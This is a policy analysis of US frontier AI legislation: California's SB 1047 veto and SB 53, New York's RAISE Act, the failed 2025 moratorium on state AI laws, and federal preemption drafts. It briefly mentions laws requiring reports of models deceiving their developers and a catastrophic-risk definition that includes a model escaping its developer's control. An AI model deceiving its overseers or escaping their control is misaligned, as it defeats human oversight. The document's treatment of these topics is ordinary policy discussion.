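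Keeping ordinary negligence law and adding no new grounds for suing is a consistent position. It works if ordinary law can handle an AI agent that does something its developer never intended. The SAFE AI Act's drafters evidently doubt that it can, since the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Those third parties never agreed to the risk and may be unable to show which training decision caused the harm.

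Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

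Newsom's veto gave the think tanks the outcome they wanted, but he accepted only some of their reasoning. He shared their objection that the bill ignored whether AI was used in high-risk settings. But he also objected that it left out small models, which points toward wider regulation, and he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### Regulating uses instead of models

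The usual alternative is to regulate how people use AI. A bank that used a model to reject loan applicants illegally would be liable for the discrimination, but the developer would not need permission to build the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say the appeal of this approach is that developers can experiment without licenses or complicated technical standards.

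Thierer means something narrower by regulating uses than many legislators do. In his 2025 testimony, he was willing to let states punish harmful uses under general laws, but he opposed compulsory audits and impact assessments for algorithms. Regulating uses is deregulatory only if the regulation comes after the harm, because audits and assessments are also, at least in part, rules about use, and they can burden far more businesses than a frontier law does.

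Regulating how AI is used, rather than how it is developed, is sensible for discrimination or fraud, since the same model can write a sales letter and a scam. It works less well against terrorists, who are unlikely to obey rules about use. It also works less well when a model causes harm inside its developer's own laboratory, because the developer is then the user and the distinction between development and use more or less disappears.

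As a third option, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a statute that would cover large AI developers as companies, whatever the size of a particular model. A trigger such as annual spending on AI research would avoid the DeepSeek problem for any company big enough to meet it, and a company could hardly escape regulation by keeping each training run just below a limit. A regulator could also look at security and internal testing across the whole business. The trigger would still miss small developers.

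### The First Amendment

The fear of political discretion also leads to a constitutional objection. A rule that forbids someone to publish without an official's approval is a prior restraint on speech, which American courts presume invalid. If releasing a model counts as speech, a requirement to get a license first would be hard to defend in court.

Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models and their output. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was expressive and ruled against the government's export licensing rules for it, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never decided it. Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but allowed the government to restrict what the code does. Model weights look more like the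 code in *Corley*, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. The text a model produces looks more like ordinary speech.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the First Amendment as one of several litigation risks for a licensing law, along with administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. These risks are mostly reasons to draft the law carefully. The paper finds that equal protection poses little obstacle, but that the government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model.

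The argument is strongest when officials judge a model's opinions. The Cato Institute objects to government telling companies to train models on one side of a moral dispute, and a license that depended on political balance would do that. Testing whether a model can break into a power grid has much less to do with its opinions. The danger for supporters of licensing is that one agency might judge both opinions and hazards, so a statute would have to list the hazards the agency may consider and exclude everything else.

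### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, California and New York enacted transparency laws instead. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. Hochul had insisted on changes that removed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and made the text similar to California's.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
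|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations, plus $100 million training cost | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
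| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10%, then 30%, of compute cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws divided people who had agreed about SB 1047. Ball, by then at FAI, credited SB 53's drafters with technical realism and some restraint. Thierer, testifying 11 days before Newsom signed SB 53, wanted Congress to override state rules for frontier developers and told members that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate national policy. He had made the same argument in an article with Kevin Frazier, who is now at the Abundance Institute. Much of his objection was to states writing the rules, since he was willing to have CAISI oversee the safety and security of frontier models, with more money and authority from Congress.

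The Cato Institute's fairly favorable view of the draft Great American AI Act, which would require similar frameworks and reports at the federal level, supports that reading. Cato said disclosure makes companies "show their work" and leaves a record that regulators can use if something goes wrong, while developers stay free to take risks they have planned for. A libertarian can accept disclosure more easily than a license because it helps after-the-fact enforcement work.

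AI safety organizations see companies' freedom to write their own safety frameworks as a flaw in SB 53. Under the law, a company with a weak framework complies as long as it publishes the framework, follows it and is truthful about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in its letter that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards.

The details of these laws also matter more than their short texts suggest. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws require developers to report some cases of a model deceiving them, while the federal draft does not. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that definitions can stay unsettled for years, as they have under a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, think how California carries out SB 53 will affect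 AI governance well beyond the state. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, so they have some stake in the law's success. Other states are already copying the law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact a frontier law built on safety frameworks and incident reports.

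## The proposed moratorium on state AI laws

In a short essay published by the R Street Institute on May 29, 2024, Thierer called for a "learning period" moratorium, a fixed time in which governments could not adopt new AI-specific regulation. Colorado's governor had signed the first broad state AI law 12 days earlier. If Congress had adopted the proposal that grew out of this essay, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably have been unenforceable until 2035.

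### Thierer's essay

The moratorium would have blocked new AI agencies, licensing schemes and open-ended liability, along with state and local rules that interfere with a national market. It would therefore have restrained Congress and federal agencies as well as the states. Thierer did not say how long it should last. He wanted exceptions for areas that states traditionally control, such as education, insurance and law enforcement. He also wanted Congress to make federal departments study how their existing rules applied to AI.

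Thierer expected the moratorium to give small companies and open-source developers time to grow and to let officials test predictions about AI before writing rules.

He offered two laws as models. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped state and local governments from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 limited what federal regulators could require of companies that fly people into space. That limit expires in 2028.

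Both laws were much narrower than a moratorium on AI regulation. The first was about taxes and left states free to enforce their consumer laws online. The second concerns passengers who accept the risk in writing, and lets the regulator act once a design has seriously injured someone. Most people protected by state AI laws haven't accepted any such risk. The two laws also suggest that a pause is hard to end, since Congress made one permanent and has repeatedly extended the other.

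In April 2025, Thierer recommended the moratorium to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in a filing titled *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He preferred that Congress preempt state AI laws outright, but he offered the moratorium as a fallback because he doubted that members could agree on a federal framework. At a minimum, he wanted to stop state laws on frontier models, such as SB 1047. He also suggested blocking AI discrimination laws like Colorado's.

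The committee approved a moratorium six weeks later. The timing fits the view that Thierer influenced it, but the committee changed his plan a good deal. Its version bound only the states and required no study of existing rules.

### The House provision

The moratorium was Section 43201 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained most of President Trump's tax and spending program. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

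AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces the text. It starts by giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI. It then bars states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" three technologies in interstate commerce. Because the ban was on enforcement, it would have suspended existing laws as well as future ones. The three technologies were:

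- **AI models:** software components that use computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs.
- **AI systems:** any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs wholly or partly on AI.
- **Automated decision systems:** any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences or replaces a human decision.

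The last definition covers much more than what most people call AI. It would probably include a statistical formula that a bank has used for decades to score loan applicants.

The text did not define "regulating". In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) thought the term would at least cover state standards for how companies design, test or document AI, and any taxes or liability aimed specifically at AI. They were less sure about general laws that affect AI incidentally, or about voluntary state programs. When a federal statute is ambiguous, courts often presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law, so judges might have read the ban narrowly.

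Several kinds of state law would have survived. States could enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits. They could keep a substantive requirement if federal law imposed it, or if a general law imposed it equally on other systems that do the same job. They could charge fees that were reasonable, based on cost, and equal for AI and comparable systems. The ban also exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty, which would have given states an incentive to criminalize conduct they would otherwise have punished with a fine.

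### Two laws under the ban

A general privacy statute, such as the California Consumer Privacy Act, covers businesses based on their revenue or the amount of personal data they handle. A company has the same duties whether it uses AI or keeps its records in an ordinary database. Frazier and Thierer conclude that such a law would generally remain enforceable under the moratorium.

They are probably right about what the drafters intended, but the wording supports them less well. The House text joins its three conditions (purpose, equal treatment and fees) with "and". On a literal reading, a general law would qualify only if its main purpose was also to help AI, and no ordinary privacy statute has that purpose. The California law would then survive only if a court decided that it did not "regulate" AI.

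Now suppose the state amends its privacy law to require impact assessments only from companies that use AI models. The amendment regulates a covered technology directly and imposes a documentation duty that federal law does not. The duty does not apply to comparable systems without AI, and the penalty is civil. The amendment fails every test, so the state could not enforce it, although the rest of the privacy law would stand.

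Frazier and Thierer advise states to avoid this result by writing technology-neutral laws. Instead of banning AI-driven discrimination in lending, they suggest, a state could strengthen its discrimination rules for all automated decision-making systems. But automated decision systems were one of the three technologies the moratorium covered. To be safe, the state would have to write a rule for all lending decisions, including those a loan officer makes without automation.

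### The Byrd rule and the Senate version

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill so that it could pass the Senate with a simple majority. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills on spending, taxes and the debt limit, avoids that requirement.

The Byrd rule stops senators from using this procedure for other policies. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable under two of the rule's six tests. A provision fails one if it has no effect on the federal budget, and the other if its budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether a provision complies, and keeping a noncompliant one takes 60 votes.

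The House version was clearly in trouble because its $500 million for federal computers had little to do with state law. So Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) explains that states would have to comply to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). The program already had $42.45 billion for extending internet service, and the bill would add $500 million. In principle, a state could now keep its AI laws by turning down the money.

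The more money a state would lose, the less free that choice was. Cruz said that the condition applied only to the new $500 million, which averages $10 million a state. Arnold and Bullock, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025) that courts would most likely apply the wording to the whole program, or about $850 million a state. Few governors would give up that much for an AI law. On June 27 the parliamentarian approved the provision on the understanding that it affected only the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

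Arnold and Bullock also thought companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws, as airlines have done under a similarly worded statute. A condition that outsiders can enforce in court works much like the House's outright ban. They said neither problem had been fixed by the afternoon of June 30.

### The 99–1 vote

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most prominent Republican critic. She wanted to protect laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice. In the last days of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years. They also exempted some kinds of state law, including those on children's online safety and people's rights to their own voice and likeness.

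Under the compromise, even a listed law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, since almost all of its burden falls on AI companies. R Street's article *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* dismissed this concern and predicted instead that states would abuse the exception for general laws. Arnold and Bullock had the better argument about the text, because a law written to stop AI voice cloning will burden AI more than anything else.

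Blackburn then abandoned the deal, citing "problems with the language", and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 early on July 1. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now* names Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator to vote no, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

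The senators who led the opposition had different reasons. Blackburn said in *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars, and objected to making states choose between consumer protection and broadband. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), other Republicans valued their states' AI laws or worried about their internet grants. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also opposed the provision. Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse.

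The margin overstates the Senate's opposition to a moratorium. Once the compromise had failed, Republicans who favored a moratorium had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to lose. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that had fought the provision, says it failed because of how Cruz had to write it for reconciliation, not because nearly every senator opposes a ban on state AI laws. The House vote is also a poor measure of support, since members were voting on the president's entire tax bill.

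The moratorium failed despite powerful support. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) lists the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios among the backers, along with Microsoft and Meta. AEI's Will Rinehart had called it "a pragmatic compromise" in a comment that Cruz's committee circulated.

### Counting the patchwork

Supporters said the states were creating a "patchwork" of conflicting rules, and they usually cited the number of bills as evidence, such as the 1,000 in Thierer's May 2025 testimony. R Street's article on the Blackburn-Cruz deal wrongly referred to "over 1,000 AI-related laws", when the figure was for bills.

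MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation for clients, published a later and widely used count. Its brief *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (November 21, 2025) found that 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025 had become law, or 12%. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly. Its total includes study committees, education funding, and bills on driverless cars and facial recognition. It also includes right-to-compute laws, which limit regulation and which the Abundance Institute promotes.

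Only 26 of the 136 laws put mandates on private companies that develop or use AI, and 15 of those were narrow rules for businesses using AI in a particular field, such as health insurance. Another 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 restricted only government agencies, and 26 contained no mandates.

Other trackers got different totals because they counted different things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) included only bills that could affect private-sector AI. The count in Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* ends in June. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), which disputes the patchwork claim, found more new laws than MultiState did. It also reports a figure of 136, but that counts only laws from states that Trump won in 2024, and the match is a coincidence. MultiState's full-year update, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, adds a few laws from the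 last weeks of the year.

| Count for 2025 | Bills | Became law | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, November | 1,136 | 136 | Anything related to AI; 26 laws with private-sector mandates |
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 144 | The same; 28 laws with private-sector mandates |
| Consumer Federation of America | 1,065 | 219 | AI bills in all states |
| Brookings, to June 27 | 260 | 22 | Measures related to AI |
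| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 | Bills that could affect private-sector AI |

The number of bills is therefore poor evidence of a patchwork. About one in 44 of the bills in MultiState's November count became a law with duties for private companies. In 2025, no state passed a broad algorithmic discrimination law like Colorado's, and Colorado postponed its own until June 2026. Thierer complained in his filing that state bills define terms like "developer" and "high-risk" inconsistently, but if a bill fails, the only burden its definitions place on a company is the time its lawyers spend reading them.

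Even so, a low count doesn't prove that the burden is small. A company that sells nationwide has to follow the strictest large state, and eight of the 26 laws with private-sector mandates came from California. Thierer calls this the "Sacramento Effect". It is a better argument than the 1,000 bills, but it supports preempting a few laws with national reach much more than it supports suspending the rest. The House text would have stopped states from enforcing a civil ban on sexual deepfakes if the law was specific to AI.

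### Removing state rules without federal ones

Critics objected most to the absence of any federal rules to replace the state laws. One told the Kiowa County Press that "the complete lack of any regulatory structure" that would preempt those laws seemed new. The law review article *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) adds that the provision would have ended the states' role as testing grounds for policy.

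Frazier and Thierer replied that the moratorium would not create a legal vacuum, because states could still enforce their general laws and pass new ones that did not single out AI. Federal agencies would keep all their powers, and Congress could add to them at any time. They also argued that Congress had used the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 to preempt state law without creating a new regulatory system.

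The reply doesn't work for the duties in SB 53, because no general law requires a company to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident in its laboratory. Frazier and Thierer named the RAISE Act as an example of what the moratorium should prevent.

Their precedents are also weaker than they appear. The Federal Communications Commission already regulated telephone companies in 1996. Frazier and Thierer cite airlines and medicines as further cases of preemption, but the Federal Aviation Administration and the FDA oversee safety in those industries. Their only clear example of Congress blocking state action and putting nothing in its place is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which dealt with taxes.

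The moratorium is also in tension with Thierer's belief in trial and error, since state laws are a way to find out which rules work. His best answer is that a state's experiment affects more than that state when it binds companies everywhere. That is true of California's frontier law but not of laws like Nevada's rule against letting AI do the core work of a school counselor. The House proposal would have suspended both kinds of law for a decade without requiring any study of the results.

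In her statement, Blackburn objected to blocking the states before Congress had acted, not to federal preemption itself, which left room for a different deal. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also thought the moratorium could come back as part of a broader federal framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025).

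## Overriding state laws in exchange for federal rules

After the Senate vote, supporters of preemption mostly shifted from seeking a pause alone to seeking a national framework. Thierer opened his September 2025 testimony by urging Congress to write one promptly. Two months later, President Trump posted that the country must have "one Federal Standard", and the R Street Institute (2025) called for a comprehensive federal framework.

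This was a smaller change for Thierer than it looks, because he had offered the moratorium only as a fallback. The word "framework" could also describe a law that overrode state laws and replaced them with very little. The think tanks still had to decide which federal duties they would accept in return, and Dean Ball of FAI was early to draft an answer as legislation.

### Ball's "Be It Enacted"

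Ball had recently left a job in the Trump administration when he wrote *Be It Enacted* for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The Foundation for American Innovation carried it on October 2, 2025.

His draft statute would create two disclosure duties. Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks, much as SB 53 requires. Developers of language models with many monthly users would have to publish a model specification, which describes how they want the model to behave, with an annex on any changes they make for children. In return, for three years states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health.

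The two triggers apply to different companies, which a single compute threshold could not separate. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, probably has enough users that it would have to provide a model specification, but too small a research budget to have to provide a safety report. Safe Superintelligence spends a lot and plans no product until it reaches superintelligence, so it would have to provide only the safety report.

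Ball did not propose changing ordinary liability law. He had come to think that the common law, which judges develop case by case, already lets people bring suits against AI companies that Section 230 has never let them bring against websites.

Under Ball's proposal, the disclosure duties would be permanent, while the limit on the states would expire automatically, which should appeal to people who distrust preemption. Their best objection is that developers would do very little in return. Ball himself says that most frontier developers already write safety documents of this kind, and that they could hardly do less to get three years of preemption. Someone negotiating for the states could reasonably ask developers for more.

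Ball admitted that nobody agreed on what federal AI law should contain, and he described preemption at that stage as "the destination without the travel". Because of the same uncertainty, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wanted Congress to divide authority between the federal government and the states step by step, over several years, but Ball thought the states were legislating too fast for a gradual approach.

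### The December 2025 executive order

Congress adopted neither idea, and the attempt to put a moratorium in the defense bill failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order whose stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in WLF 2026, the blog of the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation). The order relied on lawsuits, money and a request for legislation.

The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of the laws it considered onerous. The order singled out Colorado's law on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results.

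Commerce was to deny states with onerous laws, as far as federal law allowed, the BEAD broadband money left over once they have paid for building networks. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. This was Senator Cruz's approach without new legislation, which made it legally weaker because an agency can impose only the conditions that a statute permits, while Congress can attach new ones.

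The order also directed two White House advisers to recommend a bill that would preempt state AI laws. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, and state governments' own use of AI. The child safety exemption addressed an objection that had helped defeat the moratorium.

The lawsuits needed a constitutional argument because Congress had passed no general AI statute for state laws to conflict with. Kevin Frazier had offered one in Notice & Comment, a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though farmers in other states raise most of the pigs. Frazier accepts that farmers can build new pens for the California market, but argues that training a second frontier model for one state is impractical, so a state that regulates training in effect regulates it for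 everyone. This is a good argument against a state law that dictates how to train a model, but it has little force against SB 53, because a company can write one safety framework and sell the same model everywhere.

The Justice Department's first case concerned a different kind of law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which applied to companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The Act required these companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and those using the systems also had to assess the systems' effects. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court to challenge the Act (*xAI v. Weiser*), and the department intervened on xAI's side.

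Colorado then replaced the Act before it took effect. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes the new law, SB 189, as less onerous and friendlier to business. The Act's opponents got much of what they wanted, but it is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed, because Governor Jared Polis had asked legislators for revisions the day he signed the Act, and they had already postponed it once. SB 189 also removed most of what xAI was challenging, so the case is unlikely to show how far a president can go against state AI laws without Congress.

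### The coalition letter and the March framework

On January 28, 2026, 43 organizations sent Congress a letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The signatories included state free-market institutes and technology trade associations such as NetChoice. Of the eight think tanks, only R Street and the Abundance Institute signed, represented by Thierer and Neil Chilson.

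The letter asked Congress to preempt "certain" state laws for a limited time while members worked on a durable national framework, but it didn't specify which laws or how many years. Like the moratorium, the proposal would block state laws first, and federal rules would follow only if Congress agreed on them. The signatories replied that existing laws would still apply in the meantime, and that a time limit would avoid locking in rules before people understood the technology. Both points are fair, but a temporary ban gives the companies it protects little reason to help write permanent rules, especially if they expect Congress to renew it.

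The White House released its own framework for legislation in March. Frazier, then an adjunct fellow at the Cato Institute, welcomed it because it would let states keep enforcing existing laws that protect children and communities. He said that if states kept regulating AI "out of fear", excessive bureaucracy would prevent the country from realizing its hopes for the technology.

Marsha Blackburn, who had opposed the moratorium because Congress had not legislated first, released a rival draft that month, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to WLF, her draft would preempt state laws that conflict with it. This clause would add little, because the Constitution already makes a valid federal statute prevail over a conflicting state law. States could often keep stricter rules. The free-market groups would therefore have received weak preemption in exchange for the "open-ended" liability that Thierer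 complained about.

Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, took a less direct approach with their Future of AI Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law and have it help other agencies develop voluntary best practices. WLF thinks this would allow federal agencies to occupy the whole field of AI regulation. That seems optimistic, because courts rarely find that voluntary guidance displaces state law.

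### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on June 4. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Bullock writes that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and that Trahan agreed because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks.

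The draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer could not stay under the line by moving work to a later stage. A developer with between $50 million and $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a report on each new model and tell CAISI about serious safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum lists this lower revenue test among the draft's changes to the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million would have three further duties:

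- They would publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, including when they use a model only inside the company.
- They would hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI twice a year.
- They would give that auditor access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from one of a few kinds of model behavior, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

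The auditors would check whether a company keeps its promises and whether its precautions are good enough, which the draft defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. This is close to the benefit-cost test that Thierer has always wanted. Auditors would also need two numbers that nobody knows how to estimate well, and an auditor who expected enormous benefits could approve a very dangerous model. Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed willful misconduct. This immunity would remove one reason to be careful, and it fits badly with the free-market preference for letting courts deal with harm.

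Two provisions would make the federal rules stronger than SB 53. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which California cannot easily do. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework. Each day of a violation would also count as a new violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

CAISI would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It currently has $15 million, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. It could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows.

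| | Ball's "Be It Enacted" | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Laws aimed at AI developers in four areas | Any law "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model |
| Length of preemption | Three years | Three years |
| Trigger for the main federal duties | Research spending, or number of monthly users | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue |
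| Main federal duties | Publish safety practices; publish a model specification | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; undergo audits |
| When the federal duties expire | Never | After three years |

The two plans differ most in the last row. Ball's disclosure duties would remain in force after his preemption expired. In the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the developers' duties, the audits and CAISI's legal charter would all lapse on the same day as the limit on the states. Trahan's office says the preemption's expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged. It would, but Congress would be renewing or losing everything at once, and companies that disliked the audits could wait for them to expire.

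For up to a year after the bill became law, California could not enforce its requirement to publish a safety framework, and no federal requirement would have replaced it. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, preemption would begin that day and end on January 1, 2030, but large developers would not need a federal safety framework or an auditor until January 1, 2028. Only the reports on new models and the most urgent incident reports would be required immediately. Most large developers would probably leave their existing frameworks online in the meantime, but they would not have to.

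The draft covers more than frontier safety. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes, among many other provisions, a rule requiring employers that announce a mass layoff to say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. The rule would apply to many companies that have never trained a model.

### What "specifically regulating" would cover

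The federal duties would apply to a few companies, but the preemption clause covers every AI model, however small. This mismatch causes much of the dispute about the draft.

Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal versions. It lists other laws that the draft would simply preempt, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. Removing that law would help start-ups and open-source developers, which is the kind of relief the free-market groups say they want from preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Readers disagreed even about the frontier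 laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Illinois's law would survive.

The draft preserves general laws, common-law remedies and rules about what happens after a model's release. Bullock doubts the last exception would protect as much as it appears to, because no earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and courts tend to look at what a law does. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. By the same logic, a state law about chatbots might be preempted if a company could obey it only by retraining its model.

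On this reading, the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also override several states' rules on chatbots for children. Bullock advocates AI safety laws and has an interest in reading the clause broadly. But the draft's definition of development supports his reading, because it includes fine-tuning and decisions about whether a model is safe to release, and many protections for children depend on those steps.

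Bullock still calls the draft bill the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone has proposed, although he thinks passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He expects that most AI safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if its preemption clause clearly replaced only the three state frontier laws. That small amendment to the 269-page draft would suit anyone whose main worry is conflicting frontier rules, but not Thierer, who also wants to stop laws like Colorado's.

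### Objections from both sides

AI safety organizations disagreed about the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor on state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already run ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to refuse it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits and the attention to catastrophic risk, but thought a federal law should protect at least as much as it preempts.

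Other supporters of regulation were willing to accept the override of state laws. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports the policy writer Anton Leicht's view that the bill would begin building the federal expertise needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a Democratic Congress to pass something better would lose time. Bullock agrees about the expertise. The counterargument is that a three-year ban would stop the states, which have passed frontier laws while Congress has not.

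The audits also have a gap, because an auditor could recommend changes but the draft does not clearly require a company to make them. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version they introduced would require it. This requirement would satisfy many AI safety advocates, but would also give a private auditor something close to a veto over how a company manages risk.

Industry already thought the draft went too far. NetChoice, which had signed the January letter asking for preemption, objected that the audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. Some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow. Others rejected preemption altogether, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called it a "non-starter". Leaders of two labor unions opposed the draft as a gift to the AI industry. House Democrats also did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms.

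The Cato Institute (2026) welcomed the draft "regardless of its specifics". It argued that the Constitution gives Congress responsibility for AI policy, and that neither a patchwork of state laws nor a series of temporary executive orders is a good substitute for federal legislation. This position is more principled than tactical, and it commits Cato to accepting some federal rules it dislikes, because an ordinary bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate.

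### From Cantwell's framework to the FRONTIER Act

By the fall, the federal rules offered in exchange for preemption went well beyond disclosure and audits. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The free-market groups oppose licensing mostly because it would let the government block releases, so they would have to decide whether a single national rule is worth accepting if it includes that power.

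Cantwell published six principles for a federal law on October 7. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a response to catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. According to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026), they include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. This was a considerable change from her bill with Young, which had relied on voluntary practices.

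In Cato's response two days later, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) thought a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only with a "unifying, preemptive statute". He argued that experience with other digital technologies had shown that a patchwork is costly and confusing.

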